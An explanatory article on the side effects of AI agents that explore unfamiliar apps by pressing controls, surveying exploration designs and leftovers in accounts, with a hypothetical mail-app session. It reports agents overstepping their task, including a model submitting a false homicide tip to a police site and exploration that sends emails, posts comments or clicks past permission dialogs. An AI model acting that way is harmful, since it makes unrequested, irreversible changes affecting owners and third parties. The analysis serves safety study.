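# Side effects of AI agents exploring unfamiliar applications

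## Learning an application by using it

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software through its screen, by tapping, clicking, typing and scrolling. Some of these agents explore an unfamiliar application before anyone gives them real work. They press buttons, open menus, fill in forms and write notes on what each control did, and the notes serve as a manual during later tasks. But they do this in working software, often in somebody's account, and can create records or send messages that nobody wanted.

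Suppose an agent opens a team's notes app for the first time. Next to each note is an unlabeled icon of a box with an arrow, which might archive the note, share it with colleagues or delete it. If the user wants a private note archived and the agent guesses wrong, it shares or deletes the note instead. The agent can examine the icon more closely or press it to see what happens.

### Why agents meet software they do not know

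Agents get much of their knowledge of software from training on trajectories, which are recorded sequences of screens and actions from single runs. These recordings cover few applications. In *OSExpert*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate that current agents are trained on around 100 digital environments, and they name Tableau, a program for charting data, as one that rarely appears. For *CUA-Master*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) searched for instructional videos on more than 650 applications. They wanted alternatives to recordings by human annotators, who are expensive and cover a limited range of programs.

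650 is a small number compared with the amount of software available. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimates that developers released about 600,000 new apps in Apple's App Store in 2025 and about 560,000 more in the first half of 2026, according to The Star's *‘Vibecoded’ apps are flooding the App Store. Is that good for Apple?* (2026). Many of those apps will never have more than a few users, but any of those users could ask an agent to operate one.

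Professional software is harder still to cover, because an agent learns little from an empty installation. *Gym-Anything* (2026) gives the examples of a radiology tool, which needs annotated CT scans, and a business accounting system, which needs transaction histories and vendor accounts. Some developers generate practice software instead. In *SoftwareGym*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) produced 182 artificial applications in twelve categories. An agent may pick up general habits from such programs, but it cannot learn from them what the box with the arrow does in a particular notes app. Existing training data also does not cover a company's internal tools or next month's redesign of a familiar program.

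### Exploring beforehand and learning on the job

An agent works in a loop: it observes the interface, decides on a next step, acts, and observes again. Bai, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient GUI Agents*, write one turn of the loop as

aₜ ∼ π(g, oₜ, mₜ)

where π is the agent's way of choosing, g is the user's goal, oₜ is the current view of the interface, mₜ is whatever the agent has kept in memory, and aₜ is the action that results.

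In an exploration phase, the agent runs this loop before any real tasks to find out how an application works. In *Scaling Synthetic Task Generation for Agents via Exploration* (2025), the goal g is not a user's task but one generic instruction to explore a named app "exhaustively to access all features, functionalities and data stored on the app". After each run, a second model uses the recorded screens to describe the functions and data the agent came across, and the agent is given this description for its next run on the same app.

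As an agent explores, it writes notes on what each control does, and these notes form its app document. During later tasks, they enter the loop through mₜ. Exploration can also produce executable scripts, recorded trajectories, and graphs that map each screen to the screens reachable from it (*PhoneCLI*, 2026). The PhoneCLI system compiles the results of exploration into fixed commands.

Trial and error during a task differs from exploring an application beforehand, although the individual clicks may look the same. The survey *Towards Pervasive Distributed Agentic Generative AI* (2025) separates an exploratory phase before deployment from learning in live use, where the agent stores its successes and failures as it serves a user. *AppAgent* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) had earlier made a similar division. Most wrong presses during a task happen on the way to a result the user requested,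 but nobody has requested a result from exploration, so every lasting change it makes is a side effect. An agent that aims for full coverage will also reach controls that no ordinary task would touch, such as the one that closes the account. However, developers have much more choice about when and where exploration happens than they do with a live task.

People need to explore too. In *From Interaction to Impact*, Zhang, Schoop and colleagues (2024) asked volunteers to record themselves taking consequential actions in phone apps. In the pilot, participants often could not tell whether they could complete an action until they reached its last step, and one searched several tabs for the password setting. The researchers then added an exploration phase before each recording.

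### What the agent perceives and what it can do

Agents can read an interface in up to three ways. A screenshot shows the screen as a person would see it. On the web, an agent can also read the page structure, the tree of elements from which the browser builds the page. The third is the accessibility tree, a structured list of controls with their names and roles, which software provides for blind users' screen readers.

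Each has gaps. A screenshot lacks structure, as Bai and colleagues note, while the two trees are often incomplete or don't match what is on the screen. The accessibility tree may identify the box with the arrow, if the app's developer gave the icon the hidden name "Share". Otherwise the tree contains only an unnamed button, and the agent learns nothing new. Dihan, Hashem and colleagues (2025) point out in *WebOperator* that the standard accessibility tree also omits the browser's pop-up alerts. Their web agent reads a flattened tree with these alerts added, since an alert may be an error message or a request for confirmation, and a request for confirmation is often the last warning before a deletion.

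An agent explores an application with the same actions as an ordinary user. On a phone, it taps, long-presses, swipes, types and goes back. In a browser, it clicks, fills in fields, picks from drop-down lists, scrolls, switches tabs and opens URLs. Some agents, including the one that Yu and colleagues trained, can also run text commands. An agent with a mouse pointer can hover over a control without clicking it, which makes some apps display a label. Going back returns the agent to the previous screen but does not undo what it did on the screen it left.

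### The path of a click

When an agent taps an icon, the operating system passes the tap to the app, which runs the code its developer attached to that icon. That code may only redraw the screen, for example to open a menu.

The code may also save data on the device. Android apps keep their state in databases, file storage and configuration files for settings (Lee, Jin and Lee, 2026, *Improving Proficiency and Efficiency of Android GUI Agents via Self-Generating Tool Actions*). A website can store cookies and other small records in the browser.

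Often the code also sends a request to a server. Browsers and many apps do this with HTTP, the web's protocol, in which every request has a method. GET requests retrieve data, while POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE requests usually create, alter or remove something on the server. For example, Google's *Method: permissions.create*, a page of the Google Drive developer reference, specifies a POST request that shares a file by adding a permission to it. An optional setting controls whether the server sends a notification email, and it is on by default for shares with other users. A single request that omits this setting will therefore change who can open the file and also send an email to the new user, whose inbox neither the agent nor the account's owner controls.

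An HTTP request's method suggests what the server will do but doesn't guarantee it. The current HTTP standard, hosted by greenbytes, defines the form and intent of messages but not what happens behind the interface. thoughtbot's *http safety doesnt happen by accident* quotes a passage on the side effects of requests that count as safe: most servers log each one, and a click on an advertisement often charges the advertiser. An older version of the standard, reproduced in Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *9.1.1 Safe Methods*, separates retrieval from the other methods because software represents its user, who should know about actions with "an unexpected significance to themselves or others". When an agent is clicking, the user may not be watching the screen when a warning appears.

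The stages of this path distinguish temporary from persistent state. *Temporary state*, such as scroll position or an open menu, disappears when someone reloads the page or restarts the app. *Persistent state* survives and includes saved records, settings, cookies and data on a server. A *state-changing action* alters persistent state. *Read-only inspection* means learning about an interface without such actions, for example by reading labels, hovering or opening menus. A *side effect* is an unrequested change from exploration that outlasts the step that caused it. A *leftover* is a record, setting or trace that an exploration session leaves in an account or application.

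An agent cannot always tell from a control whether using it will make a lasting change. A checkbox in a form usually changes nothing lasting until someone presses "Save", while an identical checkbox on a settings screen may take effect at once. Small changes can also carry over unexpectedly from one task to the next. Some test runs in *Not All Graphs Are Maps* (2026) began where the previous task had ended, such as on the last open tab of the Clock app or a sub-page of Settings. A restart clears this kind of leftover state unless the app saves its last screen.

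### Changing, undoing and mattering

Three properties of an action are easy to confuse: whether it changes anything, whether someone can undo the change, and whether the change matters. The field's vocabulary adds to the confusion. Dihan and colleagues call an action "destructive" if it modifies persistent state, so the label covers saving a harmless draft as well as deleting an account. That definition suits their purpose, since any lasting change can spoil their agent's attempts to return to an earlier page, but it is a poor guide to whether an action is harmful.

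Zhang, Schoop and colleagues developed a taxonomy of the effects of actions in phone apps through a series of workshops with twelve specialists. It has separate categories for effects on the interface, on the user and on other people, for reversibility, and for what remains after a reversal. The following cases, some adapted from theirs, show that these properties can occur in many combinations.

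| Action | Changes persistent state? | Can someone undo it? | Does it matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrolling through a list | No | Nothing to undo | No |
| Switching an app to dark mode | Usually | Yes, in one step | Hardly |
| Permanently deleting an empty test note | Yes | No | Hardly |
| Changing the difficulty level in a language course | Yes | Yes, once someone notices | Yes |
| Sharing a private note with a colleague | Yes | Access yes, the email no | Yes |

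The language course example comes from a workshop participant who accidentally changed the course level, did not notice at first, and found that the change altered the whole experience of learning. An undo button is of little use to users who have not noticed a change.

Actions vary in how easily and completely they can be undone. Some messaging apps let the sender retract a message only within two minutes of sending it. A customer can cancel an order with one tap before it ships, but has to send back a parcel afterwards. A reversal may also leave traces. For example, cancelling the order triggers a confirmation email, and reverting an edit in a shared document leaves the edit in its history. Pressing the same control again restores the original state if the control is a switch, but makes a second copy if it is a "Duplicate" button.

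Whether a change matters depends on the people it affects, and can't be determined from the technical details of the request alone. Zhang, Schoop and colleagues had annotators rate whether they would let software carry out an action unasked, would want to confirm it first, or would insist on doing it themselves. An action can also matter without changing anything in the app. If an agent opens a confidential note and sends a screenshot of it to a model on a remote server, the note's contents have left the device even though the note is unchanged.

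### Why pressing is hard to replace

The surest way to learn what a control does is to press it, but pressing it also carries out the action. For example, an agent that presses an icon of a box with an arrow to check whether it deletes notes may delete a note.

*Learn from Move* (Lu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) sorts tasks into three groups by the evidence an agent needs. In the first, prior knowledge and the visible interface are enough. In the second, the meaning of a control is hidden, and an interaction reveals it directly. In the third, the agent has to work out how its actions relate to the responses, which takes more than one interaction. For example, it may have to move an unmarked slider several times before the scale becomes clear. A cautious agent can handle the first group without changing anything, but it can't learn what it needs for the other two without interacting.

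What an agent learns from pressing a button may not justify the side effects. The agent learns by comparing the screen before and after, but many of a click's effects don't appear there. When it presses a "Share" button, for example, it may see a dialog close and record that the button closes the dialog, even though the application is also sending an email. The same control can also behave differently in another state. For example, logging in to a bank from abroad may trigger extra security checks that logging in at home does not.

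Developers can save a snapshot, which is a copy of a whole virtual device or machine, before the agent explores and restore it afterwards. They can also give the agent a disposable account, which is made only for exploration, holds no real data and is discarded afterwards. Both methods protect only what is inside the virtual machine or account. If the agent emails a note to a real colleague, restoring the snapshot resets the device, but the colleague still has the email.

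## How exploring agents decide what to press and what to record

An exploring agent repeatedly chooses which control to try next and what to record about the last one. Its choice of controls largely determines which side effects it causes, and its notes affect whether anyone can find them later. Researchers at Tencent set a pattern for later designs in December 2023 with AppAgent, which operates Android phones.

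### AppAgent's exploration loop

At each step, AppAgent receives a screenshot and an XML file that lists the interactive elements on the screen. The system draws a semi-transparent number over each element, so the agent can write "tap(5)" without working out coordinates, which the language models of the time did badly. Zhang and colleagues describe an exploration session that runs as follows:

1. The agent receives a task to carry out in the app.
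2. It examines the numbered screenshot and chooses a tap, a long press, a swipe, a text entry or Back().
3. After the action, it compares the new screenshot with the old one and works out what the control did.
4. It writes this into the app document. If the document already has an entry for the control, the agent revises it.
5. If the page seems unrelated to the app's main purpose, as an advertisement would be, the agent stops exploring there and calls Back(), which works like the phone's back button.
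6. The session ends when the agent completes the task or has taken 40 steps.

Suppose the task is to archive a note, and an icon of a box with an arrow is labeled 3. The agent calls tap(3), and the note vanishes from the list. Archiving would have this effect, so the agent records that the icon archives notes, then ends the session. But deleting the note would produce the same before and after screenshots, and nothing in the loop requires the agent to open the archive and check.

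Zhang and colleagues preferred assigning tasks to having the agent visit every screen, because a task keeps the agent on the controls that matter for operating the app. Assigning tasks probably also limits side effects, since an agent learning to archive notes has little reason to open the billing page. But somebody has to write the tasks, and *GUI-explorer* (Xie, Shao and colleagues, 2025) lists this manual work among the weaknesses of earlier exploring agents.

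The researchers tested AppAgent on ten apps, including Gmail, Telegram, Twitter and the shopping app Temu. They do not mention whose accounts they used, whether they reset the apps between sessions, or what the sessions left behind. They argue that working through the screen improves security and privacy because the agent needs no deep access to the phone's system. This limits what the agent can reach in the operating system, but within a signed-in app it can still do almost anything the account's owner could do by hand.

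### Four verdicts on each action

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AppAgent v2*, kept this loop and added a reflection step. After each action, the model receives both screenshots, a description of the action and the overall task. It then returns one of four verdicts:

- BACK: the action was wrong, and the agent should return to the previous screen.
- INEFFECTIVE: the agent gives a reason but writes no documentation.
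- CONTINUE: the action did not do what the agent expected or move the task forward, but the agent documents the control.
- SUCCESS: the action moved the task forward, and the agent documents the control.

The agent also keeps irrelevant actions on a "useless_list", which the model sees when it chooses again.

These verdicts measure progress on the task. If the agent shares a note while trying to archive it, the right verdict is BACK. The agent returns to the previous screen, but the note stays shared. The list at least discourages it from making the same mistake with the next note.

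### Choosing without an assigned task

Many newer designs no longer assign the agent a task. In *Look Before You Leap* (2026), for example, the agent has only a fixed number of interactions. Agents can use these interactions in several ways.

The simplest method is to press things at random. In *GUI-ReWalk* (2025), an agent starts with a random walk, then a language model infers a plausible goal from the screen where the walk ended, and the agent pursues that goal. Random choice requires no understanding of the app, but it wastes many steps. *LLM-Explorer* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, 2025) compared several explorers on 20 Android apps, with two hours for each app. It counted the activities they reached, which are the components from which Android apps build their screens. Monkey, an official Android tool that sends random input, performed more than 20,000 actions and reached 31% of activities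 on average. Human volunteers reached 67%.

A breadth-first explorer tries every control on a screen before going deeper, while a depth-first explorer follows one control as far as it leads and then returns for the next. Both would visit the same places given unlimited time, but on a limited budget they are likely to cause different side effects. In an email app, a breadth-first explorer soon presses the one-tap controls in the inbox, such as "Archive", but may run out of steps before it finishes writing a message. A depth-first explorer may open a new message, fill it in and press "Send" before it has tried the second button in the inbox. Zhao and colleagues ran the testing tool DroidBot with its default depth-first policy, and it reached 49% of activities.

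Liu and colleagues' OSExpert system also works depth-first. For each branch, a planner proposes the next step, a second module carries it out, and a third classifies the result as an intermediate state, a terminal state or an error. A terminal state normally means the agent has completed one of the application's functions. The system saves the successful sequence as a skill, so its search is designed to complete the functions it explores. After an error, the agent revises its plan and tries again, up to four times.

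A novelty-driven explorer prioritizes screen elements it has not seen before. *AUTO-Explorer* (Guo, Gao and Shou, 2025) describes one built to collect training data from Windows software and websites. It clicks a random button it has not clicked before, compares the elements on the screen before and after, and picks at random from those that just appeared. When a click reveals nothing new, the run stops and the agent starts again elsewhere.

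Guo and colleagues gave each strategy 500 actions in each of ten environments, then trained the same small model on each strategy's data and tested how often it could locate a control from a description. The model was right 42% of the time with their explorer's data and 33% with data from a random walk. When they had GPT-4o choose the controls that seemed likely to produce meaningful and varied results, accuracy was 28%. They attribute such differences mainly to weak strategies repeating actions and discovering fewer new states.

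Zhao and colleagues offer a further reason not to let a language model choose every action, which is that it tends to favor an app's main functions and overlook unusual ones. Their explorer therefore uses the model only to group similar controls and to write text for input fields. Ordinary code does the choosing. In simplified form, the loop is:

```
observe the first screen; mark its controls "unexplored"

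while the app has unexplored controls:
    if the current screen has any:
        pick one of them at random
    else:
        pick one at random from the whole app
        go to its screen by the shortest known path

    if it is a text field:
        ask the language model for a plausible entry

    perform the action and observe the new screen
    mark the action "explored"
    mark any new kinds of control "unexplored"
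    if this is the same kind of screen as before:
        also mark the action "ineffective"
```

LLM-Explorer reached 65% of activities at a cost of about $0.11 per app. DroidAgent, which uses language models to plan and judge its actions, reached 60% at $16.31. The low cost makes long sessions practical, and LLM-Explorer's coverage leveled off only after about 1,500 steps, compared with AppAgent's limit of 40. LLM-Explorer also treats "Delete", "Send" and "Sign out" like any other control, keeping each on its list until it has pressed the control or failed to reach it.

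Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SEE*, give each control e a score:

s(e) = s_sem(e) + s_lay(e) − p_hist(e)

The first term measures how relevant the control is to this category of app and to navigation. The second favors important regions of the layout, such as the top and bottom bars, and the third penalizes repeated or near-duplicate choices. A language model picks from the highest-scoring controls, though a small random element occasionally leads the agent to choose a lower-scoring one. The formula has no term for the consequences of pressing a control. In a messaging app, "Send" is highly relevant to the app's category and would probably score well until the agent has used it.

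Other agents set their own goals. The agent in *Empowering GUI Agents via Autonomous Experience Exploration and Hindsight Experience Utilization* (2026) lists tasks based on a website's homepage and then works through them. GUI-explorer combines goals with depth-first search. A language model proposes up to ten tasks based on the current screenshot and the list of screens the developer declared in the app's manifest file. The agent attempts one task for up to 30 steps, proposes more from the screen it has reached, and continues to a maximum depth of five.

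The manifest stops the model from inventing functions that the app lacks, but it also shows the agent consequential functions that are not on the current screen. For example, the manifest of the music player Retro Music declares a screen called ShareInstagramStory. An agent viewing a page of frequently played songs might then set itself the goal of sharing the top song to an Instagram Story.

### Returning for the next branch

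After following one branch, a systematic explorer has to return to where the branch began. Xie and colleagues chose depth-first search partly because it reduces this work. The first follow-up task starts where its parent task ended, so the agent needs to restore that state only for later follow-up tasks. This also means the first follow-up task starts with any changes the parent task left behind, such as a new playlist or a different setting.

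OSExpert returns to a branching point by restarting the environment and replaying the stored actions that led there, including any that change state. If the agent creates a chart and then finds six things to try on the next screen, it will create the chart once when it discovers the screen and six more times to return to it. In a desktop program, unsaved charts disappear with each restart. But one of the applications Liu and colleagues used, Tableau Public, runs on the web, and restarting a browser does not delete anything the agent has saved to an online account.

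The agent in *Learning Reliable GUI Agents under Imperfect Priors* (2026) tries to return to the parent screen after every action. If it lands somewhere unexpected, it also records that transition, then replays a known route from the start. It restarts the app only when no such route is available. Both methods are meant to restore the screen, which may look the same even though the data behind it has changed.

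### Why coverage and novelty reward lasting changes

*Toward Autonomous UI Exploration*, which introduces a benchmark for exploring agents, defines exploration as maximizing the set of actionable components that an agent discovers. In *Scaling Synthetic Task Generation for Agents via Exploration*, the agent is likewise instructed to keep reaching new states. Under such objectives, an action's value depends on how much it reveals, so creating a record counts in the agent's favor if it exposes new buttons, and leaving the record behind carries no penalty.

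Some screens appear only after the agent has changed something. Open Tracks, an app that records routes by GPS, has one screen for viewing a marker's details and another for editing the marker. Both require a marker, so creating one lets an agent cover more of the app. The volunteers in the study by Zhao and colleagues missed these screens because creating a marker fails when the GPS signal is weak. The study's explorer found them and reached 67% of the app's activities, compared with 50% for the volunteers.

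A form may not let the user continue without a valid email address, so an explorer that types nonsense gets stuck. In a contacts app, LLM-Explorer entered the name "John Doe", a phone number, a postal address and a matching email address. Zhao and colleagues count this as a strength because plausible entries pass the app's checks. But such entries are also more likely to be saved, and the resulting record may be harder to recognize as fake than a row of random letters.

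An explorer can also mistake a lasting change it has made for a new part of the app. Zhao and colleagues note that a contact list changes whenever someone adds or edits a contact, which creates a potentially infinite number of states. An explorer that identifies screens by their exact contents could keep adding contacts and count each longer list as a new screen. LLM-Explorer avoids this by treating screens with the same structure as a single state.

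Goal-driven designs can prompt directly for tasks that make changes. GUI-explorer prompts for tasks that cover "viewing, editing, sharing, etc." The examples in the prompt include posting "Great content!" as a comment on a recommended video and liking the top comment on another post.

These objectives do not favor every kind of change. Liking a post usually reveals little, so a novelty-driven agent has no reason to like a second one. Deleting the only note in an app also removes that note's screens, and signing out may end the exploration. An agent that planned far enough ahead would leave such actions until last or avoid them, but LLM-Explorer and AUTO-Explorer choose at random from the controls that qualify.

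It is harder to establish how much the choice of strategy matters in practice, because Zhao and colleagues measured activities, time and the cost of model calls, but not how many records each explorer created or deleted. Monkey reached less than half as many activities as LLM-Explorer, but it may have left more changes behind because it performed many more actions and could press the same button repeatedly.

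### What the agent writes down

Most of these agents learn from the difference between two screens, but they differ in how they handle screens that hardly change. GUI-explorer compares a compact fingerprint of each image and discards pairs that nearly match. Xie and colleagues take a near-match to mean that the action was invalid or the app failed to respond, but a tap that saves data in the background would also produce one.

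LLM-Explorer's "ineffective" mark has a similar problem. When LLM-Explorer decides whether two screens are of the same kind, it ignores details such as text, scroll position and whether an item is selected, which keeps its map of the app small. But if the agent turns on a switch in the settings and nothing else on the screen changes, LLM-Explorer marks the action as ineffective, even though the new setting may be permanent.

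*UI-KOBE* (2026) handles this case better. Its agent takes a structured snapshot of each page's state and performs one action at a time. When an action leaves it on the same page, the agent records a loop from the page to itself, along with a summary of what changed. The document can then show that a switch changes a setting. It still omits effects that never appear on the page, such as an email to a colleague.

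Even when the change is visible, the agent may misread it. Xie and colleagues tested models on 500 controls from 43 apps, giving them the screenshots and accessibility trees from before and after each interaction. They counted a model's description as correct if it contained at least half of the keywords human experts had chosen. GPT-4o failed on 13.4% of the controls.

An entry may also be correct in only one state of the app. In one of Xie and colleagues' test tasks, an agent had to save a word in a dictionary app. The icon was solid, which meant the word was already saved, but the agent did not recognize this. It pressed the icon again and removed the word from the saved list. A note that the icon "saves the word" would have been accurate on first use but would have led to the same mistake.

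AppAgent v2 stores each control's Android ID, label, text, appearance, position and function. GUI-explorer stores a cropped image of each control with a sentence or two about what it does, and Xie and colleagues collected more than 1,300 such entries across 46 apps. Recording whether an action changes persistent state and how to reverse it would help with side effects. Neither format has a separate field for this, although the description may mention it.

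Both systems also tell the model to keep descriptions general. If tapping an area opens a chat with John, AppAgent v2's prompt instructs the model to write that it opens "the chat window", without the name. This makes the note useful for other chats, but the app document then cannot serve as a record of what the agent did. Someone who wants to know whether John received a message needs the trajectory, with the exact screens and actions in order. LLM-Explorer keeps such a raw trace alongside its summaries.

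### Limits built into selection

Several designs restrict what the agent presses. In *Learning Reliable GUI Agents under Imperfect Priors*, the explorer first sorts the controls on a screen by region type, then prioritizes navigation and functional regions. It interacts only a few times with regions full of similar content, such as the posts in a feed, and skips advertisements and promotional cards if the model recognizes them.

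Because the budget is small, an agent that has learned how one post works does not need to open or like fifty more. The ban on advertisements prevents clicks that could cost an advertiser money. But the limits are a poor match for the risk of an action. A functional region, which the agent explores early, may contain the "Send", "Save" and "Delete" buttons, while most taps in a feed may only open a post.

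LLM-Explorer's grouping has a similar effect. When a file manager shows a list of files to import, the agent treats the files as one control and imports only one. LLM-Explorer also returns automatically when an action takes it into another app, so it doesn't explore a dialer it reached through a contacts app, for example. Zhao and colleagues consider this a shortcoming because some screens in the contacts app can be reached only through the dialer. They suggest letting the agent explore outside the target app for more steps, which would improve coverage and also lead it to press controls in a second app.

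To keep exploration stable, Guo and colleagues' AUTO-Explorer ends a run when an error or warning dialog appears, and it saves the preceding steps as examples of errors. Ending the run could also prevent damage if the dialog asks for confirmation before a deletion, but not if it only reports that the deletion has taken place. In SEE, by contrast, Fan and colleagues record permission dialogs and service agreements, together with the way past them, as normal steps, because agents will meet them in real use. Getting past such a dialog can leave a lasting change, such as access to the user's contacts or an accepted contract.

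### How the developers deal with side effects

The table compares how these explorers choose actions, how they return to earlier screens, and what their developers describe that bears on side effects.

| Explorer | Choice of action | Way back | Bearing on side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppAgent, Zhang and colleagues | Model works toward an assigned task | Back button | No mention of accounts, resets or leftovers |
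| AppAgent v2, Li and colleagues | The same, with a list of useless actions | Back button | Emulator; user handles passwords and payments, but only during later tasks |
| LLM-Explorer, Zhao and colleagues | Random choice among unexplored groups of controls | Known path or app restart | No discussion; agent stays within one app |
| GUI-explorer, Xie and colleagues | Self-generated tasks, depth-first | Restores an earlier state | Advice on human oversight in real deployments |
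| AUTO-Explorer, Guo and colleagues | Random choice among newly revealed controls | Starts again from the initial state | Run ends at error and warning dialogs |
| OSExpert, Liu and colleagues | Model's plans, depth-first | Restart and replay | Advice on human oversight where stakes are high |
| SEE, Fan and colleagues | Scored controls, with some random choice | Back action | Permission dialogs and agreements count as normal steps |
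| *Learning Reliable GUI Agents under Imperfect Priors* | Navigation and functions first, with budgets | Parent screen, replay or restart | Controlled devices; no budget for recognized advertisements |

The most explicit safeguard in the table is the safety check in AppAgent v2. The agent examines the current screen and hands control to the user if the next steps involve a password, a payment or another privacy concern. It continues once the user has completed the sensitive part and typed "finish". Li and colleagues describe this check only for the deployment phase, when the agent carries out real tasks and can consult its app document. During exploration, the agent has not yet learned what many of the controls do. Their emulator protects the physical phone during this phase, but not any online account the agent is signed in to.

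The advice on oversight also mainly concerns later use. Xie and colleagues recommend human supervision for real deployments, particularly in healthcare and finance. They add that they used only open-source or publicly available apps and collected no private user data. This addresses data privacy, but not what happens to a comment that the agent posts under a stranger's video while learning how the comment button works.

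## What an exploration session changes in accounts and data

Where an exploring agent makes a change largely determines who notices it and whether the account owner can reverse it. Anyone can see a comment the agent posts under a stranger's video, but many changes are harder to find. The agent can grant a permission deep in the settings, mark a message as read or use up a free trial, and the main screen may look the same afterwards.

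### Where leftovers land

The taxonomy by Zhang, Schoop and colleagues has 35 specific categories for the properties of an action. The table below groups the changes an exploration session leaves behind by location, because someone checking an account afterward mainly needs to know where to look. The examples are typical controls, and details vary by app.

| Where it lands | Example control | Who notices | Can the owner restore it? |
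|---|---|---|---|
| Device settings and permissions | "Allow" on a request for location access | The owner, if they check the settings | Yes, except for data the app has already collected |
| Objects created, edited or deleted in the account | "Delete" on a note | The owner, when they next need the note | New objects yes; edits and deletions only if the app keeps old versions or a trash folder |
| Messages, likes, follows and invitations | "Invite" in a shared workspace | The recipient, often before the owner | The invitation yes, the notification no |
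| Orders, trials and subscriptions | "Start free trial" | The owner, perhaps only at the first charge | By cancelling in time, though the owner may not get a second trial |
| Histories that steer recommendations | The play button on a video | The owner, if the suggestions become odd | Partly, if the service lets users delete history entries |
| Unread markers and read receipts | An unread message in a list | The sender, if the app sends receipts; the owner may miss the message | The marker yes, the receipt no |
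| Account standing (lockouts, rate limits, fraud flags) | "Log in", pressed repeatedly with a wrong password | The service first, then the owner who cannot get in | Often only the service can |

The owner can reverse changed settings and delete stray folders, so the main difficulty is finding them. To restore a setting, the owner also needs to know its previous value. If an agent changes how long a phone waits before it locks, the settings screen shows only the new value.

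A message to someone else is harder to take back, because the recipient has a copy. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the model was assigned to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. This was a test rather than an exploration phase, but GUI-explorer and similar agents also invent their own tasks on unfamiliar screens. The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them in October. They then found it in the website's records, where it had been marked as spam and had not been passed on.

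According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had instructed the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or make destructive submissions. These rules cover several rows of the table, but they did not prohibit submitting forms. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting a sensitive form as one of four categories of unintended action and describes the real-world impact of the cases as minimal. This tip did not reach investigators because the receiving side labeled it as spam, but nothing on the agent's side had stopped the submission.

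An agent can also change an account without pressing anything that looks like a button. Opening an unread message marks it as read, and playing a video can affect what the service recommends next. Zhang, Schoop and colleagues left recommendation effects out of their study because these are subtle and hard to quantify, although the taxonomy mentions a social media feed that changes after someone interacts with one type of video.

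An agent's actions may together damage an account's standing even if no single action would. For example, a service might accept each of 200 page loads but block the account because they arrived within a few minutes. The agent's notes on individual controls would not include the reason for the block.

People also disagree about what an owner can restore. When two annotators independently labeled the same recorded phone tasks for Zhang, Schoop and colleagues, they agreed on the overall level of impact 95% of the time but on the reversibility category 55.5% of the time. The right-hand column of the table is therefore a rough guide. Whether a change can be undone in a particular app may depend on a deadline or a trash folder that an outsider doesn't know about.

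### A mail app in 40 steps

In this hypothetical example, an agent explores a mail app in a browser while signed in to the owner's everyday account. It tries each new kind of control it finds. The app sends read receipts automatically, and nobody cleans up afterwards.

| Step | What the agent does | What remains at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scrolls down the inbox | Nothing |
| 2–3 | Opens the sort menu; chooses "Oldest first" | New mail appears at the bottom |
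| 4 | Opens an unread message from Priya, a colleague | No unread marker; Priya has a read receipt |
| 5 | Presses the star | A star on Priya's message |
| 6 | Presses an icon of a box with an arrow | Priya's message is in the archive |
| 7 | Opens an unread newsletter | No unread marker |
| 8–9 | Presses "Unsubscribe"; goes back | The owner is off the mailing list |
| 10–14 | Selects a message; presses "Move to"; presses "New folder"; types "Projects"; presses "Create" | A "Projects" folder with the message in it |
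| 15–19 | Presses "Compose"; picks the first suggested recipient, Tom; types the subject "Meeting tomorrow"; types "Please see the details below"; presses "Send" | Tom has an email about a meeting that does not exist; a copy is in "Sent" |
| 20–21 | Opens "Sent"; returns to the inbox | Nothing |
| 22–23 | Opens a message the owner has already read; presses "Report spam" | The message is in the spam folder, and later mail from the sender may go there too |
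| 24 | Opens the settings | Nothing |
| 25–26 | Turns dark mode on; turns it off again | Nothing |
| 27–30 | Opens "Signature"; types "John Doe, Sales"; presses "Save"; goes back | New emails end with this signature |
| 31–33 | Opens "Automatic reply"; switches it on; goes back | People who write to the owner get an out-of-office message |
| 34–36 | Opens "Notifications"; switches off alerts for new mail; goes back | The owner gets no alerts |
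| 37–38 | Returns to the inbox; presses the search field | Nothing |
| 39 | Types "invoice" and presses Enter | "invoice" is in the search history |
| 40 | Opens the first result, which the owner has already read | Nothing |

Thirteen of the 40 steps leave changes behind. The owner can reverse most of them in a few clicks after finding them, but cannot reverse Priya's read receipt, Tom's email, or any automatic reply sent before someone turns the feature off.

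The leftover changes also make each other worse. The app tells people the owner is away, while new mail arrives at the bottom of the inbox without an alert. Priya has a receipt for a message the owner has never seen. If Tom writes back to ask about the meeting, he will get an automatic reply, and the owner may not see his question for some time.

The agent could leave the account in this condition even if it wrote a correct note about every control in the table, including the automatic reply. A developer could reduce the damage by labeling whatever the agent creates as a test object and deleting it afterwards, but this would not recall the email to Tom.

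### How small chances add up

The mail session has as many steps as AppAgent allows, but some explorers run much longer. The effect of length is easy to calculate if each press has the same probability p of making a lasting change, independently of the others. One press then leaves nothing behind with probability 1 − p, and n presses all leave nothing behind with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability of at least one lasting change is therefore

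1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each press has a 2% chance of making a lasting change, the probability of at least one such change in 40 presses is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%, and the expected number is 40 × 0.02, or 0.8. In *Toward Autonomous UI Exploration*, each agent takes 2,000 actions. If all of these were presses with the same 2% chance, about 40 lasting changes would be expected, and a run with none would be practically impossible.

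| Assumed p | Chance of at least one change in 40 presses | Expected changes in 2,000 presses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 18% | 10 |
| 2% | 55% | 40 |
| 10% | 99% | 200 |

All three values of p are assumptions. In the mail example, about 33% of steps leave something behind, but that short session includes many kinds of leftovers. The true figure will depend on the app, how the agent chooses controls and what counts as a change. For example, p is much higher if search-history entries count than if only messages to other people do.

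The formula also indicates roughly how reliable a safeguard must be. To keep the chance of any lasting change below 5% over 2,000 presses, p must be below about 0.0026%, or one press in 39,000. That is far too strict for harmless changes such as a new sort order, but it may be reasonable for payments or account deletion.

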